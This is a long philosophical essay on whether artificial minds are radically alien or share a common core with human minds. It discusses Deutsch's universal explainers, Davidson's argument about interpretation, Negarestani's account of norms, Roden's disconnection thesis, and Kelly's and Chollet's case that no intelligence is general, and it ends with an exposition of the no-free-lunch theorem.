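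OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), has his own reason for taking the difference seriously. *An Alien Mind* begins in mid-2023, when a research project called RLSlow convinced him and a colleague that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a chain of intermediate thoughts. They spent the night at the office thinking about the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves".

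According to a summary by the software company MindStudio, he calls such minds alien because developers produce them by repeating a simple optimization process with an enormous amount of computing power. The resulting minds can handle abstract concepts and imitate parts of human behaviour, though nobody programmed them to. Researchers can study small pieces of them, as neuroscientists study circuits in a brain, but can't fully explain the whole. In MindStudio's reading, such a mind could have huge effects without matching ours point by point, as long as it exceeded us in enough of the areas that count.

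The difficulty of explaining these systems is weak evidence that they are alien, because nobody can fully explain a human brain either. Their uneven strengths are better evidence, and they raise the question of what "smarter" means when two minds are good at different things.

### Strange intelligence and the single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the linear model of intelligence, in which every mind has a place on one scale, with narrow machines below humans and superintelligence above them. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to combine all possible goals and environments into one number.

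Suppose one machine scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 3 in vision, and another scores 4 and 8. If the subjects count equally, both average 6. If mathematics counts double, the first machine averages 7 and the second about 5.3. If vision counts double, the first averages 5 and the second about 6.7. Each set of weights gives a precise result, but we can't determine which weights to use by examining the machines.

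A machine that did at least as well as another at everything, and better at something, would still rank higher however the abilities were weighted. So we can say that a mind has improved when it gains an ability and loses none. But when a gain in one ability comes with a loss in another, the ranking can depend on the weights, and such trade-offs are likely to be common among minds with very different forms.

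Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and intelligence that departs from its pattern "strange". They admit that these words are anthropocentric, but prefer them to a scale whose anthropocentrism is hidden. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mechanisms. They find AI stranger than octopuses, because an octopus, like us, has to move around, find food and mate, whereas an AI has none of these needs and gets its goals from its makers.

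Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, confidently gives it the wrong label. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel report, Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against the view of critics who have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a creature immune to them. On a linear model, a silly mistake suggests a low position on the scale, but if abilities vary independently, it only reveals a blind spot, which can still make a system dangerous to rely on.

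They also predict that machines with superhuman strengths and odd gaps are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at practically everything. I find this less convincing. We have some reason to expect a mind with a different form to have different weaknesses, but they may not be weaknesses by human standards. An unfamiliar machine could surpass people in everything people do and have gaps only in abilities we would never think to test.

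Mathematics is a good place to test whether a different way of thinking can reach the same result, because the result can be checked separately. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, mention proofs by AlphaProof, an AI system, for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs contained redundant or inexplicable steps, but formal checking confirmed that they were correct. Klowden and Tao also say that AI-written mathematics can look flawless while asserting that all odd numbers are prime, a kind of mistake that a human mathematician would have learned to avoid very early on.

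Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao suggest that we think about intelligence as astronomers learned to think about the Earth. Astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and later found that it was one planet among countless others, but people didn't have to stop caring about it. Human intelligence could likewise be one kind among several, with none at the centre, and people could still care most about their own.

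The comparison helps explain why someone can prefer human interests without believing that the human mind is the standard for all minds. It is less useful for judging how different other minds are, since a planet can be one among many and still be much like its neighbours. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* also invokes Copernicus, but it emphasizes what brains and computers have in common, and describes the brain as an example of computing that existed in nature long before computers did.

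### Which possible minds will exist

The main weakness of arguments from the size of the space of possible minds is that they don't show which parts of it evolution or engineering will reach. There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter strings, and hardly any of them are English words. Yet an English-language newspaper consists almost entirely of English words, because its writers don't pick letters at random.

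Counting the possible forms of mind doesn't show how likely engineers are to build a humanlike one, because nobody picks minds at random. Suppose 1,000 forms are possible and only 10 are humanlike. A random draw would produce a humanlike mind 1% of the time, but engineers' methods might do so 90% of the time.

This undermines predictions based on the map of possible minds, but not Yudkowsky's warning, which was about what we can rule out. LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out that people can safely assume a great deal about a random human, such as ordinary emotions and senses, but shouldn't expect the same of a random alien or AI. That caution is fair, but the AIs people meet are far from random. The number of possible minds supports the claim that an intelligent mind *need not* resemble ours. To show that future minds *will not* resemble ours, someone would have to know what kinds of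 minds the processes that make them tend to produce. Yampolskiy himself lists the effect of evolution and design choices on the distribution of minds as something still to study.

Evolution gives mixed evidence. Insects, birds and bats evolved flight separately, and all three have wings, so similar demands can lead to similar solutions. But their wings are built differently and work best in different conditions. In terms of Sloman's niche space, two minds that have to meet the same requirements may come to share the features those requirements force on them and differ in the rest. How much the requirements force is a question for experiments, including ones on whether separately trained systems form similar internal representations.

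A company that sells a conversational program wants people to understand it and enjoy using it, so it will probably discard versions that seem bizarre. No wild animal faced the pressure for users' approval that Karpathy describes, but that pressure comes from human tastes. It could make a system outwardly familiar without making it work like a human inside.

### The pull of human text

Language models also have a more direct link to human minds, because developers train them on what people have written. Karpathy acknowledges this in the same essay, calling the first contact with a non-animal intelligence "muddled and confusing" because the models are still rooted in animal intelligence after absorbing so much that humans made. Karpathy also says, in a remark Willison quotes, that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" and not animals, because the training works by imitating people and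 the data they have put on the internet. He thinks the models therefore start from a different point in the space of intelligences, even though they mimic us.

Language models resemble brain emulations more than aliens in that both are made by copying something evolution produced, though the copying process is quite unlike evolution. An emulation would copy the brain's structure, while a language model learns only from the words people produce and may find its own way of producing them. Imitation is therefore strong evidence that a model's behavior will be familiar, but weaker evidence that its internal workings will be.

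Klowden and Tao likewise say that current models depend heavily on human data and human feedback. They think reducing that dependence would be risky, because training models on too much machine-made material can make their output less faithful to reality. This dependence fits poorly with their image of separate planets. A language model is perhaps more like a moon made largely from the material of the planet it orbits.

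The pull might weaken as developers rely more on rewards for correctness. Such rewards favour any proof that passes the check, whether or not it reads like the human proofs that imitation favours. Klowden and Tao expect that a system trained only for formal correctness could write what they call "odorless" proofs, which might pass every test but give a human reader very little idea of why the theorem is true.

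## The case that all general minds share a common core

An "odorless" proof may baffle human readers only because it is long, in which case someone with more time, better notes or a faster brain would understand it. Or it may depend on an idea that no human mind could form. People who think all general minds share a common core tend to doubt that such ideas exist. They accept that minds can differ enormously in form, but think every general mind can understand whatever any other can, or at least has to reason in the same basic way.

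The physicist David Deutsch uses the theory of computation to argue that all general minds have equal reach. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Reza Negarestani have each argued that a mind's reasoning can't be as alien as people suppose.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch took the question to be about which types of cognition an artificial general intelligence could have in principle, including science, art, falling in love, and being good or evil. Even if a machine thought a million times faster than a person, he would say that both were capable of the same types of cognition.

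Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. People can make up for a lack of speed or memory with tools.
3. When another mind explains something, it does so by running some program.
4. People can already create explanations, and this ability isn't restricted to particular subjects.
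5. So no mind could understand anything that people could not, in principle, understand too.

A universal computer can do any other computer's job with the right program. A cheap phone could repeat a supercomputer's calculations with enough storage and time. Deutsch thinks brains are universal in this sense. He also thinks people can always catch up in speed, because they can use the technology behind any faster computer to speed up their own thinking.

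The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. He thinks extraterrestrials might have brains suited to understanding something that ours can't, just as people can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch replies by imagining someone born without a part of the brain that love requires. That part exchanges electrical signals with the rest of the brain and alters the concentrations of certain chemicals. A device could work out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and with it installed the person could feel love. Deutsch argues that special hardware for an alien's concepts would likewise be just another computer, which engineers could add.

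Patel objected that even humans don't all seem able to understand the same things. In one survey, 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, at which people can't add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thinks these people could in principle explain quantum computing, unless they have brain damage. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

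Patel also pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait that nobody has measured. That is a rather weak reply, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. If people inherit differences in how fast they learn or how much they can hold in mind, those are differences in speed and memory, which he already allows.

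### Running a program and understanding it

The step from universal computation to universal explanation is harder to defend, because a brain that can run any program doesn't automatically understand what the program is about. If a woman follows a list of instructions for proving theorems by hand, with as much paper as she needs, she will eventually write down the same proof that a computer would have printed. She might not understand the proof, or even know that the symbols have anything to do with mathematics. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese.

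Deutsch could reply that she is using the program wrongly, and that engineers should connect it to her brain, as in the example about love, so that its results become part of her own thinking. Somebody would then understand the theorem, but it might not be clear who. If the added part did nearly all the thinking, the result would resemble an alien mind with a human attached.

His remarks about apes raise the same difficulty. Deutsch told Patel that someone could in principle program an ape with a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. So an ape's brain could support a human mind, but the ape lacks the program. That doesn't mean apes as they are now can understand quantum mechanics. Likewise, even if an alien's program would run in a human brain, people as they are now might not be able to understand what the alien does.

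The argument therefore depends on step 4, that human software is already universal. That claim would be more plausible if the ability to explain were all or nothing. Road signs can express only the messages somebody has designed signs for, but an alphabet can spell any word, including words nobody has coined yet. If apes are like road signs and people are like an alphabet, there may be no higher level for an extraterrestrial to reach.

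Patel doubts that the break is so sharp. A cat may work out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle without ever having seen another cat do it. That looks like a guess followed by a test, so perhaps cats have some limited creativity and people have more, though still a limited amount. Deutsch thinks the cat is relying on a very sophisticated inherited program. A wolf chasing a rabbit has to avoid trees it has never seen, but another wolf in its place would do the same. A dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get out. Deutsch thinks telling a frightening story around a campfire takes much less elaborate programming than chasing a rabbit, but requires creativity.

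Even if Deutsch is right about cats, a system can be universal for one purpose and useless for another. An alphabet, for example, can spell every word but can't record a smell. Human explanation might cover everything that can be explained, or only what can be explained in the way people explain things. The success of science is evidence that its range is very wide, but that evidence may be biased because people tend to notice the problems they can at least state.

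### Limits of time, memory and matter

Strictly speaking, no brain is a universal computer, because universality requires unlimited memory. Deutsch accepts that there are physical limits. People die, so they can have only a limited number of conversations. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer to solve than the age of the universe. But he distinguishes limits of time and memory from limits on the kinds of things a computer can do.

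Suppose an explanation fills a billion pages. A person reading a page a minute without sleep would need about 1,900 years to finish it, while a mind that read a million times faster would need about 17 hours. This difference in speed doesn't change what each could understand in principle, but it does change what each will actually understand, since the person would die after about forty million pages.

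Memory raises a further problem, because understanding often requires seeing the connections among many things. Notes can store a billion pages, but a reader can't think about all of them at once. A rule or concept can sometimes sum up the detail. Deutsch's claim requires that people can always either break a difficult explanation into parts they can manage or add memory that works as part of their own minds. Breaking up the explanation may not always be possible. Adding memory would preserve the claim about what people could become, but the claim would then tell us less about people without the additions.

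Patel also asked whether a finite amount of matter in the universe would limit knowledge. Deutsch doubts that anyone knows enough cosmology to say, since theories of the universe change about once a decade. More importantly, a limit set by the universe, unlike one built into human brains, would also apply to extraterrestrials. He treats limits on computation similarly. If the laws of physics included a function that nobody could compute, people could still name it and study its properties, even though they couldn't use it to make every prediction they wanted.

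### Whether superhuman explanations are supernatural

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues against the idea that some explanations might be open only to superhuman minds. If humans lack only the speed or memory to understand something, tools can make up the difference. If no tool could ever help, he thinks the claim is that part of the world is inexplicable to us, which he considers an appeal to the supernatural. Someone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well accept the Greek myth that Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld brings winter, because people could claim whatever they liked about such a realm.

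Deutsch made a related point to Patel. No experiment could disprove the idea that some problems are insoluble, but the same is true of the idea that a robot with a few prepared lines had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Deutsch takes a claim of impossibility seriously only if it comes with an explanation of why the thing is impossible. Mathematicians have given such explanations for certain problems by proving that no general method can solve them.

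This is a good reply to anyone who uses a superhuman explanation to account for something in particular, since saying that a storm happened "for reasons that only a superhuman could grasp" explains nothing about the storm. The reply is weaker against someone who merely suspects that such explanations exist, because they might fit the laws of nature but require a concept that human minds can't form.

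Creatures that could tell stories and argue a little but could never learn algebra would be wrong to call algebra supernatural. Deutsch would probably reply that no such creatures could exist, since anything able to argue could eventually learn algebra. That may be true, but it restates the claim that the ability to explain is all or nothing, which the appeal to the supernatural was supposed to help defend.

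### Davidson on interpreting another mind

The American philosopher Donald Davidson came to doubt claims about alien minds by thinking about translation. Philosophers and anthropologists sometimes say that other cultures or periods have their own conceptual schemes, or systems of categories that organize experience, and that no one can translate between two schemes that are different enough. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) asks what could show that another scheme was that different.

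He starts with a small misunderstanding. A ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats are similar, but the smaller mast is in a slightly different position. Your companion might have made a mistake, but if his eyesight and view are good, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You interpret his words so that his belief about the boat is sensible.

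Someone who meets a completely unknown language has to do this with almost every sentence. At first she may be able to tell which sentences the speakers accept as true, but not what the sentences mean or what the speakers believe. If she knew either, she could begin to work out the other. Davidson thinks she can start only by assuming that the speakers are mostly right and pairing their sentences with the conditions in which they accept them. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thinks that if we want to understand other people, "we must count them right in most matters".

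Charitable interpretation still allows us to attribute mistakes to a speaker. A visitor might think the moon is made of salt. But if we also translated her as denying that the moon is in the sky, that it shines at night and that it looks round, we should suspect that she wasn't talking about the moon. We can identify her mistake about the salt only because we agree with her about many other things. So if we could interpret hardly anything a creature said, we would have no good basis for attributing detailed beliefs to it. We would then have no basis for calling its beliefs radically different from ours, whereas if we could interpret most of what it said, it wouldn't be so alien.

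Davidson considers a way around this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. The Saturnians could then tell us that Plutonian is a language. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If one of them said so, we should wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian word for "translating".

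This seems too strict. Suppose the Saturnians traded with the Plutonians, and the ships they told us to expect always arrived on the right day with the right cargo. That would be decent evidence that the two were communicating. Davidson could reply that the trade would also let us start translating Plutonian, but we might never get beyond a few words for cargo.

Davidson also looks for a definition of a conceptual scheme that doesn't mention translation. One idea is that a scheme organizes experience. But organizing a closet means arranging the things in it, so experience would have to contain separate items, such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe. A language that picked out those items would already be a lot like ours. Another idea is that a scheme fits all the possible evidence. Davidson thinks this just means that the scheme is true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true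 but impossible to translate.

Davidson's reason for rejecting even this possibility comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to produce, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson infers that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation into one we know. This is probably the most disputable step, because Tarski's requirement may show what we need in order to state a theory of truth for a language without showing that a sentence can't be true unless we can translate it.

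Davidson explicitly denies on his last page that he has proved that all speakers share a single conceptual scheme, though people sometimes read him that way. He argues that if it makes no sense to say that schemes are different, it makes no sense to say that they are the same either. His argument makes it hard to justify calling a mind radically alien, but it does not show that every mind has a human core.

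### Negarestani on reasons and shared norms

The philosopher Reza Negarestani argues in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) that general intelligence requires language, shared norms and self-consciousness, whether it runs on neurons or on something else. Moynihan (2019) explains in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* that the book follows an imaginary infant AI called Kanzi, named after a real bonobo that learned to use artificial languages. Negarestani first gives the AI the abilities it needs to respond to its surroundings, then those it needs to take part in conversation. By the end, it can think about an objective world and about itself as the one thinking.

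The argument starts from the fact that a judgement can be wrong. If a broken thermometer shows 20 degrees in a freezing room, the reading is wrong only by the standards of the people who use it, because the thermometer has none of its own. Negarestani holds that a mind must be able to treat its own judgements as right or wrong, and that describing what it does is never enough to establish what it ought to do. It gets its standards by taking part in a shared language, in which others can challenge what it says. It also has to recognise its judgements as its own, or it couldn't take responsibility for correcting them.

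Negarestani therefore expects human-level machine intelligence to arise only among several interacting agents. In its description of *Intelligence and Spirit*, the publisher Urbanomic connects this view to the German philosopher Hegel, who thought that many agents together constitute mind. In an earlier essay for e-flux, Negarestani described reason as converting sentience into sapience.

That distinction is central to the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, and the philosopher David Roden explains it in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*. A sentient creature can respond differently to different things, like a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red objects. A sapient creature can also give reasons and ask for them. A person who says that something is red commits herself to its being coloured, and other people can object if she then denies that it is coloured.

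Davidson argued along similar lines that believing something requires the idea that one could be mistaken, which requires language. His example was a dog that seems to know its master is home. If the master is also the president of a bank, Davidson thought that without speech we have no real way to settle whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home.

Capable creatures that don't give reasons are a difficulty for Negarestani's view. An octopus can get an awkward box through a hole without justifying its method to anyone. He can reply that the octopus is sentient but not sapient, and he may well be right. But if "general intelligence" means competence at a wide range of tasks, he needs to show that no solitary, speechless system could have it. If it means the ability to give and assess reasons, his conclusion is much easier to defend, but we learn less from it about what a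 very capable machine would have to be like.

Roden objects that nobody has explained how shared norms could begin. He uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a rule called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. A girl who has only worked with numbers below 57 has done what both addition and quus require. Her past answers don't determine whether she has been adding or "quadding", so they can't settle whether 5 would be the wrong answer to 60 + 70.

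Punishing mistakes doesn't solve the problem. In an example by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, Emma and John live before there is any real language. John points at something and makes the sound "That's red", and Emma kicks him. John might have broken any of countless rules that fit the kick. The kick would express one of them if Emma already had a definite thought about what he should have said, but the theory is meant to explain how such thoughts are possible in the first place.

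Brandom's defenders might say that behaviour follows a norm if a competent interpreter would read it that way. Roden, in the 2017 paper and again in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, answers that this relies on an interpreter whose own abilities remain unexplained. His objection makes it harder to be sure that every possible agent must have norms, since no one can yet explain how we came to have ours, but it doesn't show that an intelligent being can do without them.

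### Nagel on facts beyond human concepts

Davidson's argument concerns what people could recognise, but something can exist even if no one can recognise it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this possibility in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats navigate by echolocation, and Nagel assumed that there is something it is like to perceive the world this way. He argued that humans can't know what it is like from their own point of view. He also thought there could be facts that humans would never comprehend, however long the species lasted, because our minds are not built to form the necessary concepts.

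Deutsch would say that an artificial addition to the brain could supply the bat's experience, just as it could supply the capacity for love. He could also point out that scientists can explain how echolocation works without knowing how it feels. The bat is therefore a better example of an experience people can't have than of an explanation they can't understand.

Nagel's later example, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), is more relevant. Some people's mental age never passes nine, and they can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If such people were the only ones who had ever existed, Maxwell's equations would still describe electricity and magnetism. If one of them wondered whether there were truths that none of them could ever understand, the answer would be yes, even though he couldn't give an example. Nagel thinks we could be in the same position.

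Nagel's example of people with a permanent mental age of nine works well against anyone who says that talk of truths beyond our concepts is meaningless. It is weaker against Deutsch, who would say that these people lack speed, memory or a program, and that technology could provide any of these. The example also doesn't show that we have a similar limit. Nagel needs only the possibility of one, but anyone who claims that people can in fact understand less than some other mind needs more than that.

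### Roden's disconnection thesis

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) uses the name "Wide Human" for the whole network of people and the things that work with them, including cities, pets, mobile phones and toothbrushes. People and the rest of the network depend on each other. Roden defines a posthuman as a being that came from this network but no longer belongs to it because of some technical alteration, or a descendant of such a being. Its ancestors might be people or machines that people built.

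Unlike the usual definition, this one doesn't require a posthuman to be cleverer than we are, or better in any other way. Roden compares disconnection to the formation of a new species, which can happen gradually. A discarded phone doesn't count as posthuman, because it isn't an agent.

The definition leaves open what posthumans would be like, and Roden thinks it should. People who disagree typically argue that there are conditions every agent must satisfy and that human agents can discover them by reflecting on their own agency. If so, we already know something important about all posthumans, for example that they will use language and answer to shared norms. Roden calls this "bounded" posthumanism. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he defends an unbounded version, which holds that no one can know such limits in advance. On this view, we could find out what posthumans are like only by making some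 or becoming posthuman ourselves.

A review of Roden's *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares posthuman experience to that of Nagel's bat and describes one of Roden's main arguments. Roden thinks some features of our experience are "dark", meaning that having them doesn't help us describe them. Time, for example, seems to flow continuously. To find out whether our experience of it is continuous, we would have to examine it at ever finer scales, and our attention and memory aren't good enough. If we can't discover the structure of our own experience by reflecting on it, we should hesitate to infer what every possible mind must be like.

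Roden also describes some minds that would break the proposed rules. Posthumans might link their brains so closely that they could share rich thoughts without putting them into words. Over time they might stop using language and lose mental states that depend on sentences, such as the belief that snow is white, in which case they would have gained one central ability and lost another.

*Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) describes a more extreme case, a "hyperplastic" agent that can alter any part of its body as finely as it likes without losing the ability to make further changes. Roden assumes that mental states depend on physical states but that nobody can infer one from the other. A hyperplastic agent planning to rewire itself then couldn't work out what it would believe or want afterwards, so ideas like belief and desire would be useless to it, and to us if we tried to interpret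 it.

Roden admits that such an agent may be impossible in a world like ours. His assumption is also debatable, because the agent might learn from experience what it couldn't deduce. If one kind of rewiring had been followed a hundred times by a desire to go sailing, the agent could reasonably expect the same result the next time, and the idea of desire would be useful after all.

His 2013 paper is less extreme. In it, he sees no grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle, though people might fail to understand them in practice. The technology that created posthumans might also create intermediaries who could think both in sentences and in the new way. These intermediaries would be rather like Davidson's Saturnians, but we might have more reason to trust them because we might have known some of them before they changed.

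### What would settle the dispute

Deutsch would have to show that the human ability to explain has no built-in limit on subject matter. His own example of the ape shows that the universality of computers is not enough. A detailed theory of how people create explanations would help, because it might show that the process could produce any explanation. The best evidence against him would be a mind that successfully used an explanation people couldn't learn, even with every available aid. It would be hard to be certain of such a case, because even after a century of failure Deutsch could still say that people needed longer.

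To support a common core, Davidson's argument would have to show that a mind nobody could interpret is impossible, not just that nobody could justify believing in one. Negarestani would have to show that norms are necessary for broad capability, not just for the kind of capability people would call rational.

Roden needs only one possible counterexample, but he has to say what makes something an agent if we can't interpret it. He suggests that a minimal agent is a system that maintains itself and can exploit its surroundings to survive, as a bacterium does. So there could be agents without language or norms even if every *general* mind had both. And even if no one can know the limits in advance, they may still exist, and people could discover them by studying many different minds and checking, among other things, whether they arrive at the same concepts.

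### What a common core leaves open

Even if Deutsch and Negarestani are right, general minds could differ a great deal. Neither thinks it matters what a mind is made of. One mind might perceive the world by echolocation and another through measurements from a thousand weather stations. One might take a second to solve a problem that takes another a century. Deutsch would say they had the same reach as long as both could create explanations and get the speed and memory they needed. Negarestani would require them to be able to hold each other to account, though they could do so in any language.

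The two views also differ on what the core is. Deutsch doesn't mention a community in his argument, so a solitary inventor who never explained anything to anyone could have full reach. On Negarestani's view, that inventor would need to have learned somewhere what it means to be right or wrong.

Equal reach is also a poor guide to what a mind will do. When Deutsch discussed a finite universe with Patel, he said it would still be up to us whether to spend our resources on mathematics, music or political systems. Two minds that could understand all the same things might make that choice differently, and after a million years they might know very different things.

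## The case that no intelligence is general

Deutsch's argument that general minds have equal reach assumes that some minds are general. Several critics deny this and think every mind, including the human one, suits a certain range of problems and does badly outside it. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they rarely notice the problems they can't handle. If the critics are right, "smarter than human" has no single meaning, since a machine could be better than people at some kinds of tasks and worse at others.

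### Trade-offs between abilities

The technology writer Kevin Kelly brought this view to a wide audience in WIRED magazine. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) makes five claims:

1. Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.
2. Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
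4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

To support the first claim, Kelly asks readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. He knows of no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks people expect a ranking because they imagine evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. But cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have, since every living species has an unbroken line of ancestors going back some three billion years.

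"Meaningless" is too strong, since a machine that did everything better than people would rank above them however we weighted the different abilities. Kelly means his second claim to rule out such a machine. He thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. After 200 years of industry, he says, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

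Trade-offs make it hard for a generalist to match specialists, but a machine that lost to specialised machines in every field could still beat humans in all of them. Similarly, a good decathlete would lose to the best sprinters and javelin throwers but beat nearly everyone else at all ten events.

Kelly's third claim is partly an answer to people who, like Deutsch, rely on universal computation. Kelly infers from the limited time and memory of real computers that the material a mind runs on affects what it can do well in real time, and therefore that silicon minds will think differently from us.

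For the fourth claim, he asks what evidence shows that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. He gives some himself, for certain abilities, when he says that calculators and search engines already exceed us in arithmetic and memory. The fifth claim is more convincing. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That limits what a brilliant mind could achieve by thinking alone, but the mind could still be general.

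### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet's 2019 measure of intelligence covers only a chosen range of tasks, but he made a more radical argument in 2017. *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, in the Lifeboat Foundation's copy, opens with Good's prediction that ultraintelligent machines would design even better machines. Chollet replies that intelligence is situational. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one piece of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thinks the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence.

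Chollet imagines putting a newborn human brain into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. He doubts it would learn to use eight arms or survive more than a few days. A human brain comes with expectations about its body, such as hands that grab and eyes in a head that moves. He argues that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He adds that children who grow up in the wild without human company never develop human intelligence.

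Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He grants that the part of the brain that controls movement might never master eight arms. But he expects that people could do better through deliberate learning, by practising with an octopus-like robot from a console. He points out that people learned to fly aeroplanes and even to walk on the Moon, where evolution had prepared nobody to go. Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes humans completely general, since the Moon still resembles the Earth in important ways. For example, past experience is a guide to the future in both places.

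On children raised in the wild, Yudkowsky points out that children have almost always grown up among other people. Evolution therefore had no reason to produce a brain that could develop alone, and the absence of such a brain doesn't show that one is impossible. He also mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human, without studying human games. This is good evidence that a machine can master Go without human culture, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most of what people learn from each other has neither.

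Mind Matters (2018) quotes another of Chollet's arguments. None of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so he concludes that a single brain can't do it. This is weak evidence because hardly any of those people tried. The argument also fits poorly with his own view that human intelligence depends heavily on other people and their accumulated knowledge. If that view is right, the relevant question is what a whole civilisation can design.

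### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that, in his words, "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version for optimization in 1997.

Suppose a lamp is either on or off each night. Someone watches it for two nights and has to predict whether it will be on during the third. The three nights are the inputs, and "on" or "off" is the output. A function gives one output for each night, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. One watcher always predicts that the third night will be like the second, and another always predicts the opposite.

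| Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Predicts "same as night 2" | Predicts "opposite of night 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Right | Wrong |
| On | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | On | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |

Each watcher is right in four rows out of eight, and no other method would do better. After any two nights, exactly two functions still fit what a watcher has seen, and they disagree about the third night. If she has seen "on, on", for example, predicting "on" is right for one function and wrong for the other. The same holds for all four possible pairs of observations, so every learner is right half the time, averaged over all eight functions.

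The condition is that all eight functions get equal weight. The first two nights then provide no information about the third, so even a clever watcher can't use them to predict it. The score also covers only the third night, since the watcher has seen the other two and could simply remember them.

With other weights, some learners do better than others. People often leave lamps alone, so suppose "always on" and "always off" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six functions have 1/12 each. The watcher who predicts "same as night 2" is right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the other watcher is right with probability 1/3.

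In the actual world, not all functions seem equally likely. Yudkowsky notes that someone who considered every sequence of coin tosses equally likely would still expect tails half the time after a thousand heads in a row. Almost anyone else would suspect by then that the coin was biased, and in our world they would usually be right.

He uses coins to show how one learner can be more general than another:

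- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias, and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. It can learn any fixed bias, and a couple of hundred tosses will bring it close to 73% if that is the truth.
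- A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads and never see the pattern.

An ideal predictor that favoured sequences simple programs can generate would be more general still, though no real computer could run it. None of these gains contradicts the theorem, because each learner does worse in worlds without such patterns. The loss can be small. If the coin is fair, Laplace's rule soon predicts close to 50%, and does only slightly worse than someone who knew from the start that the coin was fair.

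The theorem therefore rules out a mind that does better than chance when all logically possible problems count equally, but not one that is better than people at nearly every problem either will meet. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't refute all of Chollet's view, though, because even a world full of patterns contains many kinds of pattern, and skill at finding one kind may help little with another.

### General and universal intelligence

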